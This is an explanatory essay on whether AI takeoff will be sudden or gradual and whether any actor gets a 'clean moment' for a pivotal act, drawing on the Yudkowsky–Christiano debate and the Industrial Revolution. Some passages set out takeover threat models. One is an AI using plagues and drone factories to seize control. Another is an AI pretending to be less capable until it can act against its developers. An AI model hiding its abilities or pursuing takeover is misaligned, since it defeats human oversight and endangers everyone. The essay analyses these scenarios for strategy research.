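# Continuous AI takeoff and the absence of a clean moment for decisive action

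## Takeoff, decisive advantage and pivotal acts

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. People who study the risks of that transition disagree about whether there will be a moment when one actor, whether a company, a government or an AI system, can settle the outcome for everyone else. Some plans for a safe transition assume there will. In these plans, a well-meaning developer reaches very powerful AI first and uses it once to remove the danger, and humanity can then take its time over the rest. Critics of these plans expect AI to improve gradually. If it does, weaker systems will already have changed economies, armies and governments by the time very powerful ones exist, so any developer will face a different world from the one the plan was made for.

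*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an account of a long debate between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, explains how strategy depends on whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. In a sudden takeoff, whoever has the first transformative AI controls the process and can skip the usual lobbying of governments, but needs every piece of safety theory ready in advance because there is no chance for trial and error. A gradual takeoff offers plenty of warning and many chances to influence events, but has "no real locus of control". People who expect a sudden takeoff should work on getting the technical details right early, while those who expect a gradual one should work on steering governments and companies.

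### Pivotal acts

The decisive action in these plans is called a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later". On that scale, hardly anything matters except whether civilisation survives the arrival of advanced AI and what it becomes afterwards. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI.

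Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning one kept narrow because people are expected to stretch the term. For example, suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, which is much easier to finish. When asked how the paper is relevant, the applicant replies that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step is true, the paper is only one small influence among a great many, and by the same reasoning almost any decent project would count as pivotal.

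Arbital's example of a pivotal act is using an AI with deliberately limited abilities to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would get about 27 years of working time per calendar day. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing everyone else. Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where red aces are superintelligences that turn out well and black aces are those that do not. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1% more slowly would be neither.

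Most discussions use the rougher example of disabling the hardware that rivals need. Developers train advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes the passage at length. In it, Yudkowsky argues that using AI to improve public debate would leave Facebook AI Research free to destroy the world six months later, whereas destroying the chips would stop it. He also argues that nothing weak enough to be harmless could prevent every other dangerous AI from being built, which is why writers usually imagine pivotal acts being done with very powerful AI. In a comment under Critch's post, Yudkowsky says he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

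Burning the chips only delays advanced AI, since people can make more chips. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post that traces the term to Arbital in 2015, criticizes people for applying it to anything that delays advanced AI for a few years or decades. According to one reply to the post, a six-year delay is pivotal if somebody also has a plan that reaches lasting safety within those six years. By that standard, the chip-burning example also needs such a plan, which people who use the example often leave out.

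### The acute risk period and decisive strategic advantage

Pivotal acts are attractive because they would end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or misusing advanced AI. During this period, one developer's caution gives no protection against another's carelessness. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* is unsure about the all-or-nothing framing but agrees that somebody has to explain how the world leaves the acute risk period, and that many vaguely helpful measures may not be enough. Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each contribute to an equally important change over time.

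A single actor who wanted to impose an outcome would need a great deal of power relative to everyone else. Having enough is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The term describes an actor's position, so an actor can have this advantage without ever using it or even knowing about it.

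The size of the lead required also depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that could overpower every army of 2018 might fail against armies that have had capable AI for three years.

Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that, contrary to a common assumption, a lead of this kind doesn't require a sudden takeoff. On his account, an attacker needs some offensive capability that exceeds the corresponding defence, and a modest edge in one crucial field might be enough. He imagines an AI that is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to take over what people have abandoned.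 This AI is far from superhuman at everything, but it must be able to maintain its own infrastructure afterwards. If it depended on power stations with human staff, its attack would cut off its electricity.

Sotala adds that an AI that cared about people now living would have to avoid such destructive methods, and so might need more sophisticated abilities to reach its goal. If so, a developer planning a benevolent pivotal act, such as disabling the world's AI chips without killing anyone, would need a bigger lead than an attacker who did not care about casualties.

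A pivotal act does not always require a decisive strategic advantage. Arbital's list of candidates includes making some humans far more intelligent than any human so far, which a laboratory might conceivably do without overpowering anybody. But if an actor tried to disable its rivals' hardware, the owners and the states that protect them would resist, and an actor able to defeat all of them at once would be close to world domination, whether or not it wanted that.

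### Jumps, speed and prior change

Arguments about whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" tend to conflate three questions: whether AI capability jumps, how fast it rises, and how much the world has changed before superintelligence arrives. Matthew Barnett collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people often used the same words to mean quite different things.

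AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, or jump in capability, by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one arrived 500 points above the best predecessor, that would be a discontinuity of about ten years. In a continuous takeoff, there are no large jumps of this kind, and each system is only somewhat better than the one before. The measure involves some judgement about which past trend to extend. Barnett notes that a person extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth.

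The speed of a takeoff is a separate matter. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a system of roughly human-level intelligence to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

A continuous takeoff can be over within a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, starting from a tenth of a point, and can't be measured directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society is transformed. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, and with the right measure anyone could have drawn the curve in advance, but people living through it would see almost everything happen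 in the last twelve months. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the common vocabulary for this reason. It describes a change of mind, from a long-held assumption that a "slow" takeoff must take more calendar time to the view that a smooth one might well be quicker.

The remaining question is what state the world will be in when superintelligence arrives. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. These speeds can differ, since a capability may exist for years before many people use it. AI Impacts informally describes takeoff in terms of impact, as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one.

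Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also concerns impact, and much of the later debate relies on it. A takeoff is slow in his sense if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. The definition is easier to picture in annual growth rates. If output doubles in T years at a steady pace, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year.

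| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the pace in 2022) | about 2.8% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, which slightly more than doubles it. If growth then reaches 60% in the fifth year and 100% in the sixth, the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, even though it took only six years. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, the economy becomes about a quarter larger over the four years, and if output then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff is fast. (Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.) The definition depends on whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In a slow takeoff, unlike a fast one, people have already lived through an enormous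 economic upheaval when the most extreme growth begins.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano says that the two sides disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects slow takeoff, chiefly because cruder versions of a technology usually come earlier and are nearly as useful, so he pictures decisions about AGI being made in a world "where everything is already going crazy". He describes his opponents as picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Economic output is an imperfect gauge of takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the chance to change the outcome may be gone before growth figures show anything unusual.

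### What a clean moment would require

Plans built around a single decisive act need more than a powerful AI, and more than a lead. The opportunity they depend on will be called a clean moment here. Both the term and the four conditions below are this text's own, though the ingredients are familiar from the literature. A clean moment is a time at which:

1. one actor can act alone, without the consent of rivals or governments;
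2. that actor has enough capability to carry out an act that ends the acute risk period;
3. the rest of the world is still too weak to prevent it;
4. the actor can recognise, at the time, that all of this is so.

Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a company might have an AI that could disable every rival's chips. If two competitors have systems that could do the same, the company is not the only one able to act and must consider how they will respond. If it can destroy the chips but cannot make use of the years this would gain, it lacks the capability that matters, because the danger returns when the chip factories reopen. If several states have spent the preceding years using AI to defend their data centres, the attack may fail. And if the company learns only afterwards that its rivals were weaker than they looked, it learns of the opportunity too late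 to use it.

A decisive strategic advantage would usually ensure that the actor is independent and everyone else is weak, but an actor could have one without knowing it. To know, a company would have to assess its competitors' secret projects, foreign militaries' defences and the real capabilities of its own newest system, possibly within a few weeks.

The shape of takeoff affects these conditions in different ways. A large jump makes it more likely that one actor is far ahead, since nobody else would have a comparable system. A rapid rise leaves less time to recognise an opening. The strength of the opposition depends mostly on how widely people already use pre-superintelligent AI (systems that are useful and disruptive but do not surpass humans in every area). A clean moment is therefore still possible without jumps. If a continuous takeoff finished within a year, before such systems had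 spread through armies and ministries, most of the world might be about as unprepared as it would be for a jump.

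## The argument that no clean moment arrives

Because small steps in capability do not by themselves rule out a clean moment, the argument that none will arrive also makes claims about who uses the earlier systems and what those users gain. It has four premises:

1. Before anyone builds a given powerful AI, somebody can build a somewhat worse version.
2. The worse version has nearly as large an effect on the world.
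3. People deploy the worse version, and many separate actors do so.
4. Those actors are therefore stronger and more alert when the best system appears.

On this argument, nobody meets all four conditions of a clean moment. The leading company has competitors with systems almost as good as its own, and governments have already used AI to find and fix weaknesses in their networks.

The first two premises are the core of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). The other two connect them to his expectation that AGI will arrive in a world already in upheaval.

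### Why Christiano expects useful precursors

Christiano defended the essay three years later in an online debate with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In one passage quoted in the transcript, he argues that if a company can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world. The investors would have collected six months of enormous profits. He applies the same reasoning to weapons. If the finished AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large military advantage, and then used it to seize the leader's assets.

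Christiano also thinks the history of technology supports his view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he prefers comparisons to technologies such as chess engines, computers and ships, all of which improved fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexamples include AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano replies that mostly individual programmers had worked on Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, and that even then the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress.

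He expected much more competition to build advanced AI. In 2021 he put spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. After that much spending, few large, cheap improvements would be left for one team to find. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

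Christiano expects AI to take over AI research gradually. Early systems help human researchers a little, later ones help more, and at some point people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people could alone. He thinks AI would more naturally overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast than when AI is already doubling in capability every ten seconds. He estimates that AI would then take something like a year to become twice as useful, and that later doublings might take six months and then three. Many people would have valuable AI for at least a short time before anyone had overwhelmingly powerful AI.

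A small lead could still be a formidable advantage. Christiano compares a 12-month lead with having aeroplanes 30 years early. So it matters a lot whether many actors have the precursors, as the third premise states, or only one does.

### Precursors with little effect

Yudkowsky accepts that people will always be able to look back from a powerful AI and find precursors that resembled it. But he denies that those precursors must have had a large effect, so he objects to the second premise. A precursor might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later AI without having 95% of its intelligence, let alone 95% of its effect.

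One of his examples is Bitcoin. A year earlier, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Another is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was a clear forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but he says only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

Christiano answers that his claim is about what a precursor can do, and that he has no strong view about how much of the technology it will contain. If some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he would expect that years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that the earlier AI would have been the one to take off.

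This deals with Bitcoin and similar cases, but it makes his view harder to use as an argument against clean moments. If the earlier system could do practically the same thing, its owner might have had a clean moment earlier. To conclude that nobody ever has one, we also have to assume that at every stage either several actors have comparable systems or the system is still too weak for decisive action.

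A similar dispute arose over measurements. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports Matthew Barnett's observation that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts text, on a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from such scores which models would be useful and which would be toys. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody could probably find smooth trend lines even as the world ended. Christiano then offered to make gradualist forecasts of whatever Yudkowsky cared about, including the number of jobs AI does and how much people pay for AI.

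Gwern and Yudkowsky are right that continuity of capability does not entail continuity of impact. Abilities can improve steadily for years with little to show for it if a task has many steps and a single failure ruins it. Suppose an AI must get 20 independent steps right to carry out an attack:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
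| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

The AI improves gradually in this example, and anyone who measured its reliability at each step could see the danger approaching. But someone who only counted successful attacks would see almost none until the AI was already good at every part of the job. The 80% version might still be very valuable in an office, where a person can correct its mistakes. So a precursor can have a large economic effect and strengthen many companies and governments while being useless for a pivotal act. This combination supports the argument most strongly, because the opposition grows stronger before anyone can act decisively. The argument is weakest when the precursor is useless for ordinary work too.

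### Nuclear weapons

Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern. No slightly weaker atomic bomb existed a few years before Hiroshima.

When an atom splits in a nuclear chain reaction, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If it is below one, the reaction dies away, and if it is above one, the reaction grows. Yudkowsky stresses how differently a reaction behaves at 0.999 and at 1.001. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has about 1/22,000 of its original strength, while one with a factor of 1.001 has about 22,000 times its original strength. About an hour before physicists achieved the first self-sustaining reaction, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, they had a pile that was almost good enough.

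Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave the same way. A system just below the threshold would make a few improvements and then find no more, while one just above it would make improvements that led to further improvements. If so, a precursor could have nearly the same design as the final system but almost none of its effect, contrary to the second premise.

Christiano answers that people had excellent reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be discontinuous, and that he would be persuaded about AI if anyone gave him reasons nearly as strong. He also argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will exist before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that "before" might mean a month before, or even an hour.

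*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* doubts the comparison with a reactor. A chain reaction below the threshold dies because it keeps losing neutrons, but an AI that has found an improvement doesn't lose it, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is above the threshold in some sense. AI can also do part of the research, and as it gets better, each breakthrough needs less human labour. Just before people stop contributing altogether, they may be contributing only a few seconds, and removing those would make little difference. Yudkowsky's threshold remains possible if some essential part of AI research requires a fully general system. But coding assistants speed up research without being able to do all of it, so the burden is on him to say what that part is.

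### The rise of humans from apes

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. The change was also fast by evolutionary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* dates the split between chimps and humans to about seven million years ago, and starts the relevant evolutionary history 500 million years ago. If we compress those 500 million years into the history of AI since 1955, the step from chimp to human takes about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a repeat of this history would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's definition.

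Christiano answers that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, and that this has little to do with inventing technology, doing science or passing on culture. Evolution could therefore leave out simple changes that would have made chimps far better at all of these. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* likens this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from near zero to millions. Companies that care about profit don't make that mistake, and AI developers care a great deal about making their systems useful. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, Christiano expects somebody to make it early, while the rest of the system is still weak.

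Yudkowsky replies that chimps are nearly useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear power station involves physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other subjects that no animal evolved to deal with. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet the same brains can learn all of those subjects. Since relatively few genetic changes separate us from chimps, he infers that a modest design change can add a huge range of abilities at once. Developers might not find the equivalent change until late, however much they wanted it.

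They largely agree that such changes exist. In a discussion titled *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one participant says that there obviously were simple changes, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether AI developers would fail to find them. Commercial pressure makes developers unlikely to overlook an improvement they already understand, but it doesn't give them an idea that nobody has had yet, so Christiano's answer is weaker if general intelligence depends on one. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticises Christiano's answer but reports moving only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and cover only a small part of what matters.

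Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*. When that account appeared in 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his slow-takeoff prediction a 69% chance of being true, about four points lower than before the debate. A fast takeoff in his sense would remove the years of upheaval that are supposed to prepare everyone else, but it would not guarantee a clean moment, since two developers might reach it at the same time.

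### Precursors that few people use

Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until AI kills everyone very suddenly. Most of his reasons concern the third premise, that many actors will deploy the precursors. One reason is slow adoption. He thinks AI might destroy the world before regulators let ordinary people buy a self-driving car. A precursor could also go unused because somebody is hiding it.

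The AI itself might hide what it can do. An AI that wanted to act against its developers but could conceal only 95% of its actions would expect them to notice the rest, so it would wait. A slightly better AI that was confident of concealing everything could act at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. During that year, its developers would get less out of it than they could, and outsiders would have no reason to prepare.

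Developers might also keep a system secret. Yudkowsky imagines one that can design impressive machinery, but not yet machinery good enough to save the world. Showing it to anyone would attract unwelcome attention and gain its operators nothing they needed, so they would keep it to themselves until they had something better.

Christiano forecasts a gradual takeoff, but he thinks a sudden one is very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start using it. All the gains they had put off would arrive at once. His forecast therefore assumes that people use AI roughly as soon as it becomes useful, at least in AI research.

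The third premise also requires many actors, which Yudkowsky questions too. He thinks Christiano is describing a world without secrets, in which everybody knows the path to AGI and competing companies have already invested in every promising part of it. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial method before anybody else had spent $100 million. In the real world, he says, important technologies often come from places where few people were looking. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of the effort that went into travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. He adds that a world as efficient as Christiano's would have had vaccine factories ready on the first day of Covid-19.

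Christiano responds that if an AI able to end the world could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky's explanation for why they don't is that regulation holds back products but wouldn't hold back a hostile superintelligence. This makes his position hard to test in advance, because he and Christiano both expect fairly steady growth for now. Yudkowsky did say that if world output grew by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought such a year would very likely come before any catastrophe, but might come too late to help.

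Some months later they bet on whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores. This is modest evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about his claim that useful precursors come first, since weaker AI systems were already in wide use by then.

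### Stronger and more alert

The fourth premise is that if many actors deploy useful precursors, they will be better able to resist whoever has the best system. Christiano writes that incredibly powerful AI will probably arrive when everyone is already "freaking out". Yudkowsky doubts that their alarm would do much good. The world was alarmed about Covid-19, he says, but rich countries stopped scrambling to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses, and American regulators kept working at their usual pace. Politicians react to crises in their own ways and may never discuss the measures that worried experts would take immediately.

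He also warns against expecting a small disaster to prompt a proportionate response. A year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was no front-page story about an attack a tenth as deadly. Even if there had been such an attack, he says, the world would not have reacted a tenth as strongly.

The four premises imply that the other actors will be stronger than they would have been without AI, but to rule out a clean moment, they must be strong enough to stop the particular thing the leader tries to do. A government might use AI to double its tax revenue and run its hospitals better, and still have no defence against a new way of breaking into its data centres. Economic growth would help it only if it spent some of the proceeds on the right defences in time.

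Governments might not have very long to act. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose forecast is discussed in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year. Four years is enough for a software company to reorganise around AI, but armies and ministries often take longer than that to buy a single new system.

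Changes during the takeoff also make things harder for the leader. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* ends with a comment by Raemon, who points out that in a smooth takeoff nobody can carefully plan a pivotal act and expect the strategic situation to be roughly the same when they carry it out. Surprising developments could make some actions impossible and others easier. Raemon finds this world potentially more frightening than one with a sudden takeoff, partly because "dumb, boring" AI systems might run out of control and kill everyone before anybody builds a superintelligence.

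## The Industrial Revolution as a transition without a decisive actor

People who expect gradual AI progress often compare it to the Industrial Revolution. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a version of this argument he had heard several times. It holds that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that progress will come from many projects and factions that learn from one another through trade and theft. If one of them gets ahead, the others will be only slightly weaker and will form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo disputed this view by scaling historical leads to the pace of AI, though he later found a big mistake in his original argument.

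History supports much of the comparison. British industrialisation was gradual, and nobody controlled it. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its machines and mechanics at home, and failed. But no coalition protected China from Britain, and the countries that industrialised early went on to rule or dominate many of those that didn't.

### Slow growth in many trades

Many historians used to picture a sudden "take-off" in the late eighteenth century, relying on Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates, which implied that British output grew by 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index and greatly overestimated growth. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) uses newer data and suggests that growth in the early nineteenth century was slightly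 slower still. The last column of the table below is derived from its growth rates.

| Period | Growth of British output per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 104 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85% | 82 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 47 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 43 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 30 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 29 |

Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double in four years. Britain's output never grew nearly that fast, so the Industrial Revolution can be a model for the smoothness of an AI takeoff but not for its speed.

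Productivity rose even more slowly than output, because much of the growth came from extra workers and equipment. According to *Factor Prices*, a study of productivity in the period, Crafts and Harley's figures imply annual productivity growth of 0.1% between 1760 and 1800 and 0.35% over the next thirty years. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by 11.6%. These are small gains for fifty years, but the population was growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without falling wages. Crafts estimates that the same population growth in earlier times would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

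Growth was slow partly because only a few industries used the new machines at first. Cotton output rose by about 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide how quickly particular trades and regions changed, and omit trades for which few records survive. They were partly right. In a later review, Crafts concluded that industrial productivity had grown faster than writers of the 1980s believed, although the overall picture "remains basically intact". Their objection also applies to the analogy with AI. If an edge in one crucial field can be enough to dominate others, as Sotala argues, a country might have such an edge while its average income hardly moves. So we also have to ask who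 held the important technologies.

James Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, probably came closest to controlling the transition. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. But according to Crafts, steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, and the steam age only began after that. Watt and Boulton therefore lost their monopoly decades before steam power mattered much to the economy. Watt's engine, a precursor with very little economic effect, fits poorly with Christiano's premise that precursors are nearly as useful as what follows them. Still, the long delay gave others time to copy and improve the engine before it could make anyone dominant.

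Other inventions came from people in different trades, including Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton in spinning and Henry Cort in iron. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes a few radical inventions from the many small improvements that made them practical, and thinks Britain was unusually good at the small improvements because it had many skilled mechanics. Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal and saved labour could pay for itself there when it would have lost money elsewhere. On either account, no single inventor was indispensable. Allen also found that ironmakers in north-east England openly told one another which furnace designs worked best.

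It is hard to name a date when anyone could have decided where the Industrial Revolution would lead. When Watt and Arkwright took out their patents in 1769, neither had much power outside his own trade. By 1815 Britain had the strongest navy and the most advanced industry in the world, but British-style spinning mills were already running in France, Belgium and the United States. People at the time couldn't easily have recognised such a date either. The phrase "Industrial Revolution" only became common in English in the 1880s, after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject.

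### Britain's attempt to keep its lead

The British government did see that its manufacturers had something worth protecting. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists laws against exporting textile technology, beginning in 1695. An Act of 1718 dealt with foreigners who recruited skilled workers, and Parliament passed further textile laws in 1749, 1774, 1781 and 1782. In 1785 and 1786 it extended the restrictions on the metal trades, and the 1786 Act also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament made enticing coal miners abroad as serious an offence as enticing factory workers.

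France was the main competitor for most of this time. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent several decades working for the French government. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he gathered details of English methods, obtained samples of tools and products, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with more prohibitions, but, as *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* recounts, the French kept recruiting key workers and acquiring British machinery.

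Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that foreign buyers who had a machine, or knew its design, often still needed experienced British engineers on the spot. Skill is harder to copy than a drawing, which should have helped Britain keep its lead, but skilled mechanics could emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 without revealing his trade and rebuilt Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and memorised what he could of the power loom. He and a mechanic had one working in Massachusetts by 1814.

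Others took their equipment with them. In an 1817 letter that Jeremy quotes, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck describes arriving in Boston with his tools. The American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get the tools out of England. He answered with a line from a satirical poem which says, in effect, that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

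Smugglers also took whole machines out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, reports that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British officials abroad rarely identified the people responsible. One exception was the consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them. The post attributes much of the controls' failure to the British state's limited capacity at the time, and some of it to the simplicity of the machines.

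The policy also divided British business. Companies that built machines wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers wanted the machines to stay in Britain. Some industrialists warned that the bans would only encourage other countries to develop their own machines. In 1824 Parliament lifted the restrictions on skilled workers emigrating but kept those on machinery, with licences for some exports. A mechanic could now legally go to Belgium and build a machine that his former employer was barred from exporting. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

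The bans may have delayed the technology's spread. Twenty-one years passed between Arkwright's patent and Slater's first mill, but a shortage of American mechanics could account for much of that gap. Either way, the technology spread despite well over a century of legal bans, which is good evidence for the premise that many actors will get hold of useful precursors.

### The countries that did not industrialise in time

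Industrialization spread mainly to countries that already had skilled metalworkers, investors and a government that wanted factories. The consequences for other countries became clear in the First Opium War (1839–42), which began after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Britain sent mostly sailing ships and a few steamers, including the *Nemesis*, an iron ship that could enter shallow rivers and tow larger warships against the wind. In 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut the main grain route to Beijing. China then ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

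Britain's military advantage over China came from ships, guns and engines that had improved in small steps over several generations, and Chinese officials had had decades to notice. They did not begin to build modern arsenals and steamships on a large scale until the 1860s, after a second defeat. The gradual pace gave China time to prepare but did not ensure that it would. Anyone who argues that a continuous AI takeoff will leave other actors stronger and more alert has to explain why those actors would use the time better than the Qing court did.

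Competition among the leading countries did little to help the others. Britain and France had fought each other for centuries, but they sent a joint army to Beijing in 1860. When European governments met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, they invited no African representatives. European states did sometimes form the coalitions that gradualists expect against a frontrunner when one of them seemed too strong, but outside Europe they often cooperated or took turns.

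Industry was only one cause of these gaps in power. Spain had conquered much of the Americas long before the first cotton mill, with the help of local allies and epidemics, and the East India Company gained control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s. Some latecomers also caught up. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, Japan had roughly half a century to industrialise before it defeated Russia in 1905.

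Britain did not have a clean moment for decisive action against the world as a whole, because it could not have treated France or the United States as it treated China. Against China alone, it came very close to having one. Gradualists can fairly cite the Industrial Revolution as a transition that no single actor won. But a small group of countries did win it, and people in Canton or Calcutta had little reason to take comfort in there being several winners instead of one.

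### Inventing first or adopting widely

To explain why some countries rose within that group, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, keep improving, have uses in many industries and combine well with other inventions. Plans for a pivotal act usually assume instead that the first developer of a powerful technology gains the most from it.

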